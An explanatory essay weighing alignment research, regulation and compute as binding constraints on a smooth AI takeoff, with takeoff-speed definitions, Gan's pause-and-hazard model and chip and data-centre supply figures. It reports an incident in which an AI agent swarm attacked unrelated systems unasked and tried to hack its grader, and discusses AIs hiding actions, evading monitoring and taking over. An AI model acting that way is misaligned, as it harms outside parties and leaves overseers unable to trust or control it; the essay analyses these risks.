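# Alignment, regulation and compute as constraints on a smooth AI takeoff

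## What a smooth takeoff is, and when a constraint binds

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from about human-level ability at AI research to far beyond human ability in most fields. A smooth takeoff has no sudden jumps, and its intermediate stages last long enough for people to notice problems and respond to them. Arguments about whether a takeoff would be smooth usually concern alignment, regulation and compute. Alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and of developing ways to tell whether they do. Regulation may slow the companies building AI, or limit how widely everyone else uses it. Compute, the processing capacity of AI chips, depends on factories, power supplies and data centres that take years to build.

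People who disagree about whether alignment, regulation or compute matters most disagree partly about facts, but they also use "smooth" and "constraint" loosely. "Smooth" can refer to the shape of the change, its length or how well it ends, and a "constraint" can be something that holds AI back or something that has to go right.

### Gradual, slow and safe

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. The research group AI Impacts summarises his categories as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). Duration doesn't show whether progress is steady, so thirty years of little change interrupted by one overnight leap would count as a slow takeoff.

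Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed a different test in 2018. He calls a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts the current doubling time at about 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% in recent times, so people would live through several years of unprecedented growth before the economy first doubled in a single year. Christiano expects a slow takeoff because whoever can build a powerful technology could usually have built a slightly worse version a little earlier, and that version would still have been very useful.

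The historical record gives some support to Christiano's test. Tom Davidson of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy turned the test into a ratio in his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023). The ratio is each doubling time of world output divided by the next, with 4 or more meaning a fast takeoff and 2 or less a slow one. He estimates that the world economy took 223 years over the doubling that ended in 1820, 83 years over the next and 33 over the one after that. Even the Industrial Revolution therefore gives ratios of only 2.7 and 2.5. AI Impacts found apparent failures of the test only before 3000 BC, in the millennia when farming spread. However, this evidence comes from a small number of transitions, and output for the early ones is reconstructed very roughly.

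A takeoff that passes the test can still be fast. By Davidson's measure, a takeoff begins when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and ends when it could do 100% of them, with tasks weighted by what people earned doing them in 2020. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, his 2023 summary of the findings, he put about 25% on this taking less than a year and about 50% on less than three years, conditional on AI reaching the 100% mark by 2100. Assuming continuous progress with no kinks, he still put about 15% on less than a year. He called his probabilities "very much in flux", but the point holds even if the numbers change.

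Davidson's estimates imply a takeoff lasting anywhere from six months to almost six years, with no jump in the curve in any of these cases. He measures progress in "effective compute", which combines the amount of compute with the quality of the algorithms (according to the abstract on Open Philanthropy's site). His best guess was that training the 100% system takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the 20% system. He expected effective compute in training to grow more than fivefold a year between the two, and thought a hundredfold possible. AI would close the gap in a little under six years at fivefold growth and in two years at a hundredfold. He also considered a gap of only about ten times, based on the difference in size between chimpanzee and human brains, which would take six months to close at a hundredfold a year.

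The word "slow" has therefore caused confusion. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, the LessWrong writer Raemon complained that readers take it to mean a longer wait. Raemon weakly expects a continuous takeoff to finish sooner than one in which AI contributes little to AI research until near the end, because people would use each generation of AI to help build the next. Raemon prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp".

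Christiano's test has a further weakness: it can classify gradual technical progress as fast. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes the problem, and a reply there, apparently from Christiano, works through an example in which people produce 100 units a year and AI output is added to that. If AI output triples annually, the first one-year doubling of the total comes when AI goes from 100 units to 300, taking the total from 200 to 400. Four years earlier AI produced about one unit, so the total rose from 101 to 200 over those four years. Ordinary growth in human output makes that a full doubling, and the takeoff narrowly passes the test. If AI output instead grows fivefold a year, the first one-year doubling starts when AI produces only 33 units, and the total has risen by only about a third over the preceding four years. That takeoff fails the test, although AI output followed the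 same kind of even curve. Because of this, the commenter raised their estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff, by the test, from 30% to between 40% and 50%, with almost all of the probability on cases near the boundary.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, rejected the picture behind the test. In the exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he said he expected economic growth to stay near 5% a year until a superintelligent system abruptly ended both growth and humanity. He agreed with Christiano that weaker systems would come first, but denied that a system with 95% of the technology must have anything like a proportionate effect. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have, but less than a tenth of the human impact on the world. He also argued that an AI able to hide 95% of what it is doing has reason to wait, while one able to hide everything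 has reason to act, so a small technical step can produce a large change in behaviour. Christiano's side replied that chimpanzees are a poor guide because evolution was not selecting for usefulness, as AI developers are. Yudkowsky thought this explained away the best evidence available about how general intelligence arrives.

Yudkowsky also thought world output was the wrong thing to watch. He observed that scientists can design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy takes up the rest of the time, so faster design barely affects the economy. Davidson partly answers this objection by distinguishing a "capabilities takeoff", the rise in what AI can do, from an "impact takeoff", the rise in what it actually changes. He guessed that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to being able to do all of them. Provided the systems are aligned, he guessed that going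 from actual use in 20% of economic tasks to use in more than 95% would take about ten years, because workers resist, organisations adapt slowly and people are cautious about handing over decisions. He expected much less of this delay within AI research. AI capabilities can therefore rise quickly in the laboratories while most workplaces change slowly, and a dangerous capability may exist long before it shows up in economic statistics.

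A smooth takeoff is not necessarily a safe one. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* rightly treats the claim that slow and continuous is safer than fast and discontinuous as something to argue for. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do virtually every cognitive task a person can.) The usual arguments, which appear in Davidson's report, are that a slower takeoff leaves more time for clear warnings to appear before the point of no return, gives researchers longer to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones but cannot yet do great harm, and allows progress to spread, which makes it less likely that one company or state pulls decisively ahead. Each of these helps only if somebody makes use of it. A takeoff could last ten years without a single jump and still end badly because nobody used the time, and a quick one could turn out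 well because the systems happened to be aligned.

### When a constraint binds

The second idea, the binding constraint, comes from optimisation, the branch of mathematics that deals with finding the best result a set of constraints allows. A constraint binds if loosening it slightly would improve that result. Even a constraint that looks severe does not bind if the best result leaves room to spare.

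Suppose a company wants to run as many AI chips as it can at one site. It owns enough chips to draw 900 megawatts, but the local grid can supply only 600, and the planning authority has issued permits for buildings that would house only 400 megawatts of chips. Every running chip needs both power and a permitted building, so the company can run only the smallest of the three amounts, 400 megawatts.

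| Change | Chips (MW) | Power (MW) | Permits (MW) | Running (MW) | What binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 600 | 400 | 400 | Permits |
| Double the chips | 1,800 | 600 | 400 | 400 | Permits |
| Double the power | 900 | 1,200 | 400 | 400 | Permits |
| Double the permits | 900 | 600 | 800 | 600 | Power |
| Double power and permits | 900 | 1,200 | 800 | 800 | Permits |

Doubling the stock of chips, probably the most expensive item on the list, adds no capacity. Doubling the permits adds 200 megawatts. Power then becomes the binding constraint, and further permits add nothing until the grid expands. If permits and power were both at 600 megawatts, raising either one alone would change nothing, and the company would have to raise them together.

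Economists brought this way of thinking to development policy. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, were objecting to the long lists of reforms that advisers pressed on poor countries. They treated an economy as a collection of distortions, such as taxes, tariffs and market failures, and wrote the effect of a small change in distortion j as follows (with the symbols slightly simplified):

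du/dτⱼ = −λⱼ + Σᵢ λᵢ · ∂(sᵢ − pᵢ)/∂τⱼ

Here u is the average person's welfare, and τⱼ is the size of the distortion. The terms sᵢ and pᵢ are the values of a little more of activity i to society and to the private parties who carry it out, respectively. Each λ is a Lagrange multiplier, which gives the direct gain from loosening one constraint slightly and equals zero where that constraint does not bind. In the data-centre example, an extra megawatt of permits allows one more megawatt of chips to run, so permits have a multiplier of 1, while chips and power have multipliers of 0.

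The sum on the right adds up the knock-on effects, which can be large enough to make a sensible reform harmful. If a government cuts the tariff on an imported part, for example, a protected industry that already makes too much of the finished product will make even more. Reformers can rarely work out these effects in advance, so Hausmann and colleagues advised governments to choose reforms whose direct gain is plainly large and "focus on the bottlenecks directly".

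They also warned against confusing the biggest obstacle with the binding one. A country may tax foreign borrowing heavily, yet abolishing the tax could do almost nothing for growth if firms there see little worth investing in. In *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, Santos and Hani compare Ghana, where schooling expanded greatly after 1970 and income per head stagnated, with Thailand, which added less schooling and grew very fast. Their chart covers only four countries, so it cannot settle what schooling does for growth, but it does show that a country can supply much more of something generally useful and get little growth from it. Santos and Hani conclude that nobody can judge whether a factor binds by looking at it in isolation, because its value depends on the other factors it needs.

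One factor depends strongly on another when the two are complements, and less so when they are substitutes. Complements, like chips and electricity, are needed together, so more of one is little use without more of the other. Substitutes can replace each other, as power from a gas turbine can replace power from the grid. The rule in the table, under which the smallest figure determines the result, is the extreme case of complements. A teaching model from a Stanford course applies the same rule to the growth rates of chips, memory bandwidth, energy and network links, though according to its notes, real systems can run partly short of several things at once. Most cases fall between the two extremes. For example, a company short of power can partly substitute chips for electricity by buying more efficient chips that do more work per megawatt. Economists use a number called the elasticity of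 substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another.

Whether AI substitutes for people or complements them also affects how gradual a takeoff would be. In the sums about tripling output, AI and people were perfect substitutes, because one amount was added to the other. If they are complements to some degree, AI also makes people more productive, so it raises total output earlier, while it is still weak. The participant whose reply gave those sums argued that even modest complementarity makes a takeoff considerably slower by Christiano's test. Another participant in the discussion thought complementarity was low enough to ignore, and so expected the faster takeoff.

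### Limits on pace and conditions for safety

Development economists can identify a binding constraint by its price, which Harvard's Growth Lab says is usually high because supply is short. This test works tolerably well for chips and electricity, because buyers bid for them, but badly for alignment. A company that lacks power finds out at once because its machines don't run. If its AI isn't aligned, the product may still run, sell and help write the next version, without any price necessarily rising.

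The difference matters because a constraint binds on a particular outcome. For Hausmann and colleagues, that outcome was economic growth. Discussions of takeoff involve at least two outcomes, how fast AI advances and whether the result is good. Alignment, regulation and compute affect them differently.

Compute limits how fast AI can advance or spread, whether or not anyone wants a slower pace, because models can't be trained or run without enough chips. Scarce compute does not make any system more trustworthy, but it may give more time to people who have a use for it.

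Alignment is necessary for safety, but its absence does not by itself slow a takeoff and may even speed it up. Davidson expects the impact of AI to rise more slowly than its capabilities if the systems are aligned, and faster if they are not. Human decisions about where to use misaligned systems limit their effects until the systems can overpower people and override those decisions. Alignment slows progress only if someone makes progress wait for it, as when a developer holds back a model until it passes certain tests.

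Regulation can limit pace directly, or it can make alignment a limit on pace. A planning rule that delays a data centre does the first, whatever the chips will run. A rule that forbids the use of a model until its developer has shown it to be reliable does the second. Suppose, in the earlier example, that a regulator lets the company run only models that have passed a safety evaluation, and that the company can produce enough such models to occupy 300 megawatts. The site now runs 300 megawatts instead of 400, and better alignment research would raise the figure. If the regulator repeals the rule, the site goes back to 400, with at least 100 megawatts running models that have passed no evaluation. The state of alignment research hasn't changed, but the shortage of it now creates danger instead of delay.

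Someone can therefore hold, without contradiction, that chips are the binding constraint on a takeoff's pace and alignment is the binding constraint on its safety. Some disputes over "the" binding constraint are between people answering different questions, but others are real disagreements. Those who regard alignment research as the binding constraint expect capabilities to keep rising regardless, and think the outcome depends on whether researchers learn in time how to make the systems reliable and check that they are. Those who point to chips, power and data centres expect physical supply to set the pace, even once AI does most of the research. Others expect laws, permits and slow-moving organisations to determine how quickly AI changes anything outside the laboratories. Critics of the whole list reply that people could lose their influence over how their societies run even if the takeoff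 were gradual and every system in it were well aligned.

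## The view that alignment research is the binding constraint

The argument that alignment research is the binding constraint on safety starts from the claim that AI companies will reach dangerous levels of capability on a schedule that depends on money, chips and competition. How dangerous a system is depends largely on what people have learned by then about training, inspecting and testing similar systems. This knowledge builds up slowly because researchers have to run experiments, find out which methods fail and check whether those that work on one model still work on the next. The risk at each stage therefore depends on how far safety knowledge lags behind capability.

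Alignment research could be the binding constraint even if alignment isn't extraordinarily hard. A problem that takes researchers ten years to solve is a serious constraint if dangerous systems arrive in three years, but no constraint if they arrive in thirty.

### How much time its holders want

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, came to this view late. In his earlier essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he called technical progress in AI "inexorable" and compared it to a bus that people can steer but not stop. By September 2026 he was arguing, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), that companies should hold back capability gains "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". He calls this pacing and distinguishes it from halting training or technical progress.

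Amodei gave two reasons. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Without being asked to, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. They also tried to hack the "grader" scoring their work. The damage was small, but Amodei thought this was only because the agents weren't capable of more. He worried that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines.

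Amodei thinks the pause that campaigners called for in 2023 made little sense at the time because nobody could have used the extra months well. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He describes current models as a "gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believes the risk would fall greatly if slowing down gave researchers even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability, and they used that time to work on alignment.

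Amodei has a stake in the outcome. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive proposed to slow, and was about to sell shares to the public. That is a good reason not to let Anthropic supervise itself, which was Karpf's main point, but it has little bearing on whether the argument is sound. Some of Anthropic's critics accept the same argument and ask for much more time.

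The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, holds this view. Lifland (2026), writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, said that getting the risk very small would take "many years of slowdown". The group thinks researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI companies' plans to use AI to speed up safety research. It would pause AI research and development as soon as possible. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and held that the right choices can make the risks "very small". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

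Olle Häggström, another critic, compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he writes that slowing to 50 doesn't avert the danger and that the driver has to stop. But the comparison assumes an answer to the disputed question, since slowing down is useless only if the driver can see almost nothing. If researchers can see some distance ahead, or can improve their view as they go, a lower speed helps, and the dispute is about how much.

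Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, makes the general argument most carefully. He says developers of advanced AI need three things: safety progress (getting better at building each new level of AI safely), risk evaluation (being able to tell how dangerous the next step would be), and capability restraint (being able to hold back when the danger is too great). Each can partly make up for a shortage of the others. For example, developers need less restraint if safety progress is quick.

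Carlsmith's basic case for restraint is that "Safety progress takes time" and developers need enough time at each stage to make the next one safe. He warns against imagining one long pause in which researchers solve alignment, after which the race resumes unchanged. He prefers standards that apply again at each new level of capability, along with a realistic way to meet them. A single company can provide some of the time by "burning a lead", or slowing down while it is ahead, but only as much as the length of its lead.

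### The argument in equations

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, turned the argument into a model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (November 2026). The model covers one AI company from when its AI fully automates software engineering to when that AI dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Over this period, the AI's capability, F, rises from 0 to 1. The company's compute, K, doubles every six months. The company uses a share x of its compute for capability research, a share s for safety research, and the rest to serve customers.

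Capability grows according to

dF/dt = φ(F) · (xK)^ε

Here φ(F) is how productive research is when the company can use a model of capability F to help. Gan lets this rise tenfold over the takeoff. The exponent ε is one half, so four times as much research compute only doubles the speed. At full speed, the company spends half its compute on capability research and needs about 15 months to cover the first half of the range and about three months to cover the second.

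Safety knowledge, S, starts at zero and grows according to

dS/dt = σ(F) · y(s)

The yield σ is the knowledge that a month of work adds when safety research gets its usual 5% of compute. The multiplier y adjusts this for larger or smaller shares. Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, since a company learns something from studying the models it has deployed. The other half is assumed to have diminishing returns to compute. Giving safety research all the compute, twenty times its usual share, then makes learning only 2.74 times as fast. The claim that safety knowledge takes time, however much compute goes into it, is therefore an assumption of the model.

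The two quantities meet in the hazard, λ, which is the rate per month at which people irreversibly lose control of AI, given that they haven't lost it already:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S)

The term h(F) is the state hazard, the danger of operating a model of capability F, and it builds up with every month the model is in use. The term k(F) · dF/dt is the step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It builds up with every unit of capability gained, so ignoring safety knowledge, the total step hazard is the same whether the company advances quickly or slowly. Safety knowledge shrinks both terms through the factor e^(−S), and adding about 0.69 to S halves them.

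The model's equation for capability does not include safety knowledge, so here too a lack of alignment raises the risk without slowing the takeoff.

Gan calculates the overall risk by summing the hazard over the whole takeoff to get a total, H, and converting that into a probability, P = 1 − e^(−H). The sum stops at the end of the takeoff because Gan assumes that an expert-level AI still under control can help align its successors.

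In Gan's main example, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, which corresponds to H = 1.386. Three quarters of this hazard falls in the last three months. If the company stops capability research for the first 12 months but continues safety research at the usual rate, which yields 0.0861 a month, the pause adds 12 × 0.0861 = 1.03 to S. That multiplies all later hazard by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36, and reduces the 1.386 to 0.493. The company's existing model stays in use during the pause, but it is still weak and adds only 0.018 of state hazard. The new total is 0.511, a 40% chance of catastrophe.

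None of this is evidence that a year's pause would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, because Gan chose the yield to produce the 40% figure and says that the numbers are not estimates. Both percentages come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), which gives them "for the sake of example" and says its authors are highly uncertain about takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment. In that paper, 40% is the risk that might remain if outside assessors judged how dangerous each company was and the government capped that danger. The 12-month pause, during which compute stands still, is Gan's own representation of that system.

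The model does show how a fairly short delay near the start can remove much of the danger if safety knowledge accumulates and carries over to later AI models. A weak AI model adds little risk while researchers learn. The size of the effect depends mainly on the yield, which is how much hazard a month of safety research removes, and Gan points out that nobody has measured it. Putting other yields and longer pauses into the same equation, with the full-speed risk held at 75%, gives the following chances of catastrophe.

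| Yield of safety research | No pause | 1-year pause | 2-year pause | 5-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's value | 75% | 40% | 18% | 3% |
| Half of it | 75% | 57% | 41% | 14% |
| A fifth of it | 75% | 68% | 62% | 44% |
| Zero | 75% | 76% | 76% | 78% |

The table helps show where Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree. At Gan's yield, two years bring a very large improvement, as Amodei expects, but the remaining 18% chance of catastrophe is far from "very small". For the risk to become very small within a year or two, either safety research must be considerably more productive than this or the risk must start much lower than 75%. At a fifth of Gan's yield, even five years are far from enough. If researchers learn nothing, waiting makes matters slightly worse, because the company keeps operating a somewhat dangerous model for longer. So Amodei was right to ask what anyone would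 have done with the extra time in 2023.

A company can also learn faster during a pause by moving its idle research compute into safety work. In Gan's model, this makes learning 2.16 times as fast, and a one-year pause at the start then leaves a 15% risk instead of 40%.

Gan also works out when the shortage of safety knowledge binds in the strict sense. Suppose a regulator caps the hazard at about 0.05 a month. With no safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard alone would be 57 times the cap, so the company has to halve it nearly six times. Even with all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the halvings take at least 17 months. Gan gives the company 30 months, 18 for a full-speed takeoff and 12 of delay before a rival catches up. If safety research were half as productive, they would take about 34 months, and the company could not meet both the cap and the deadline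 however it arranged the work.

### If only stronger models can teach alignment

The most direct objection is that delay helps little, because researchers can learn what they need only from more capable models. Deception, long-term planning and attempts to evade monitoring are hard to study in systems that can't do them well. Critics of the 2023 pause proposal said that it would leave alignment researchers testing their ideas on outdated models. Amodei agrees with them about 2023, and the same argument could be made about 2026, since today's models may be far more primitive than the systems that matter.

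The AI Futures Project accepts part of this objection. It would rather slow down late in a takeoff than early, because going too quickly is more dangerous then and because smarter AIs can do more of the alignment work. On this view, the objection affects when to slow down but doesn't show that slowing down is useless.

Gan tested when to start a 12-month pause during which research compute goes to safety. If the yield is constant and knowledge keeps its full value, starting immediately is best and lowers the chance of catastrophe by 60 percentage points. The best starting date doesn't change if the yield triples over the takeoff as models become more informative. If knowledge instead loses half its value over the takeoff, the pause lowers the chance by only 44 points, and starting two months later makes almost no difference. A long wait is better only if both changes happen together. The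 best pause then starts in month nine and lowers the chance by 48 points, compared with 45 for one that starts immediately.

Waiting for better models therefore gains about three points in the most favourable case, but these tests assume milder conditions than the objection does. Gan begins with software engineering already automated and keeps the initial yield at its fitted value, so early research is always reasonably productive. If early research taught almost nothing, as Amodei says of 2023, the case for a later pause would be much stronger. The result about lost knowledge is probably more useful, because whether methods that work on today's models will still work on much stronger ones may matter more than how quickly researchers discover new methods.

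Pausing late can be dangerous. In the main example, a pause with safety research at its usual level raises the total risk if it starts after about month 16, because the model in use is by then very dangerous and little of the takeoff remains where new knowledge could reduce the risk. Capability is also rising so fast that a company trying to pause at the last useful moment could easily miss it. Anyone who plans to pause late has to rely heavily on what Carlsmith calls risk evaluation.

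Carlsmith avoids much of the difficulty by making alignment research on real AI systems the main purpose of restraint. Researchers would work with the strongest existing models while nobody trained the next ones, and would repeat this at each new level. He also expects AI to do much of the research, since human alignment researchers are "too scarce and slow". This could greatly increase how much research gets done during each period of restraint, but the AIs would still need time, and people would have to make sure they were safe, because a misaligned model could produce flawed alignment research that looks good.

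Delay has a drawback even when researchers learn something from it. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 paper in which Nick Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. If safe superintelligence would greatly lengthen and improve their lives, then with every year of waiting, more people die before they can benefit. Bostrom finds that a delay of at most a few years is worthwhile for them, even if the risk from superintelligence starts at 99%, because the length of a worthwhile delay depends on how fast the risk falls.

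Carlsmith thinks the comparison usually favours waiting for at least a few years, especially for anyone who gives weight to future generations. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes at 0.1%. Another year of delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misalignment by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on whose interests count. Even at a fifth of Gan's yield, the risk in the table falls by about six percentage points a year between the second year and the fifth. At a yield of zero, no delay is worthwhile. These calculations exclude what a country might lose if it paused alone while a rival caught up, which Gan (2026) treats separately in *Agreements Have a Clock*.

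### If alignment turns out to be easy

Alignment might also be easy enough that it never becomes the binding constraint. Companies have commercial reasons to make their products do what customers want, and they may learn all they need to about alignment without slowing development. Even Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic's best practices are still woefully inadequate, grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects.

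However, success with today's systems is weak evidence about much more capable ones. A weak system that pursues the wrong goal usually does little harm, and people can correct it. In Amodei's account of the OpenAI incident, the damage stayed small because the system had limited ability, not because it was well aligned. Tests can reduce the uncertainty only for models that already exist. Carlsmith therefore particularly emphasizes "building the brakes", or creating the means to slow down in case stronger evidence shows that it is necessary. Preparing to slow down is much less burdensome than doing so, so the chance that alignment is easy is a stronger argument against slowing down immediately than against preparing to.

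Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, notes that other people put the risk well below 75%. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave 25% for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5 to 10%. These figures cover different events and periods, so they don't translate directly into the risk of a full-speed takeoff, but they are a reason to test the argument at lower levels of risk. Gan reran the example with a full-speed risk of 25% and scaled the rest to match, so that the one-year pause reduced the risk to 10%. With the same scaling, the pause reduces a 10% risk to about 4%.

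A reduction of six points in a year is still several times the largest reduction that Carlsmith thinks is needed to justify a year of delay. If the full-speed risk were only 1%, the pause would remove about 0.6 of a point, which is within his range of 0.1 to 1. The pause would then be worthwhile for someone concerned mainly with humanity's long-term survival, but not for someone who counted only the people alive today. Carlsmith criticises people who advocate restraint at risks this low without asking how fast safety research is reducing them, and who would lift it only given something like a formal proof of safety.

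## The view that chips, power and data centres are the binding constraint

People who see compute as the binding constraint on the pace of a takeoff point out that AI runs on equipment that takes years to make. A company can copy a better algorithm to all its machines in an afternoon, but a new chip factory takes four or five years to plan, build and bring into full production. If AI progress needs more and more chips, which some researchers dispute, even AI systems that were brilliant at research would have to wait for builders, turbine makers and electricity companies, and the takeoff would be gradual whether or not anyone had planned it.

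The argument is strongest for short takeoffs. A factory begun on the first day of Gan's 18-month takeoff would produce no chips before the takeoff ended, so the takeoff would have to run on chips that already existed or that existing factories could make. That limit is looser if chip supply is already growing quickly.

### From chip factories to data centres

AI chips begin in fabrication plants, or fabs, where a handful of companies print circuits onto silicon. The most important of these companies, TSMC of Taiwan, made one to two million of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2024, according to the research institute Epoch AI. Analysts use the H100 as a unit of measurement, so a newer chip that does three times as much work counts as three H100-equivalents. A fab's owner can raise output by installing more machines, which come largely from the Dutch company ASML and take 12 to 18 months to arrive. It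 takes about two years in total to receive the machines, install them and get most of the chips to come out without defects.

The next step is packaging, which joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. An AI chip is of little use without this memory, which supplies data quickly enough to keep the processor busy. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that a shortage of this memory developed within six months and will probably last until at least the end of 2027. Until the shortage ends, making more processors may add little to the number of working AI chips.

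Output has still grown very quickly. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total AI chip capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the capacity added each quarter has grown more slowly, at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, when companies rushed to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT, quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold.

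Growth in additions is a better guide to the future than growth in the total. The total is the sum of everything added so far, so if additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will eventually slow to that rate. Epoch AI saw hints that growth in additions was itself slowing, but they were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips. Other suppliers were growing fast. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Broadcom had doubled its shipments of TPUs, which are Google-designed AI chips, in one quarter.

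Companies then need somewhere to put the chips. In July 2026, Epoch AI counted more than 60 very large AI data centres in operation or under construction, which together represented about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's AI compute (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). That implies a world total of about 44 million. In January, Epoch AI had used its database of chip sales to estimate the total at just over 15 million (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*). Supply that doubles every seven months could not have risen that much by July, so the two counts probably differ in method or in the dates they cover.

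Individual sites have grown at about the same rate as the total. By Epoch AI's count, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when the largest was a Google site with 80,000 H100-equivalents. By June 2025, a site that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, had reached 300,000.

### What one gigawatt can train

New Carlisle has since grown to about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and a capital cost of $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. These figures make it possible to work out roughly how much training a gigawatt allows. Epoch AI's own worked examples assume that an H100 can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and that a training run achieves 30% of that speed in practice. For a 90-day run on one gigawatt:

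Chips: 700,000 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 640,000 H100-equivalents

Useful speed: 640,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations a second

Training compute: 1.9 × 10²⁰ × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations

The largest training run on Epoch AI's list used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. It produced Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. A one-gigawatt site could repeat the run in a month and would cost about $32 billion at New Carlisle's prices.

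A gigawatt can therefore power a large training run by the standards of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The following table shows how much power a 90-day run would need if the compute used in the largest run kept growing at that rate from Grok 4 onwards, on chips no more efficient than New Carlisle's.

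| Date | Largest run (operations) | Power for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 0.3 GW |
| Mid-2026 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 1.7 GW |
| Mid-2027 | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 8 GW |
| Mid-2028 | 6.3 × 10²⁸ | 42 GW |

Better chips would lower these figures, and developers can train for longer or link several sites. But even if chips did twice as much work per watt by 2028, one run would occupy 21 gigawatts. The most optimistic forecast for 2027, in *Datacenters 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026), is that builders will add about 50 gigawatts of data centres worldwide that year. A single developer is unlikely to get two fifths of that for one model. Construction alone can't sustain fivefold growth in training runs for long. In 2025 Epoch AI expected developers to sustain this growth for only another year or two, by moving compute from other uses into training.

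### Why larger projects take longer

Epoch AI's 2025 argument for a slowdown starts with investors, who aren't certain that a thousand times as much compute would pay for itself. Rather than order all of it at once, they are more likely to pay for ten times as much, wait to see what the resulting product earns, and then decide about the next tenfold increase. Each round lasts at least as long as the lead time, which is the time from planning a project to deploying the model. Lead times get longer as projects get bigger, because bigger projects need things that nobody can buy ready-made.

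| Main constraint | Developer's investment in compute | Estimated lead time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Building a giant data centre or power station | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| Greatly expanding an existing fab | $30 billion | 2 |
| Building an advanced fab from nothing | $300 billion | 4–5 |

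The table ranges from developers who can reserve chips from a cloud company a few days ahead to those who need more chips than existing fabs can make. The estimates in between cover projects with very different timelines. Meta expected its Hyperion site, of more than 1.5 gigawatts, to take four to five years, while the builder Crusoe aimed to reach 1.2 gigawatts at Abilene, Texas, within two years of breaking ground.

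Epoch AI concluded that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time (a later passage in the same article gives eight months). It applied this to OpenAI, which then had over $15 billion worth of compute and was increasing it about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate OpenAI would own a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay this until about 2035.

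The article also gave reasons to doubt that a slowdown would happen. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when a project of that size normally takes one to two years. A government could spend heavily to speed things up, and developers can apply for permits before they have the money. Investors might also learn to predict returns from test results instead of waiting for sales. Epoch AI thought none of this would be enough to prevent a slowdown.

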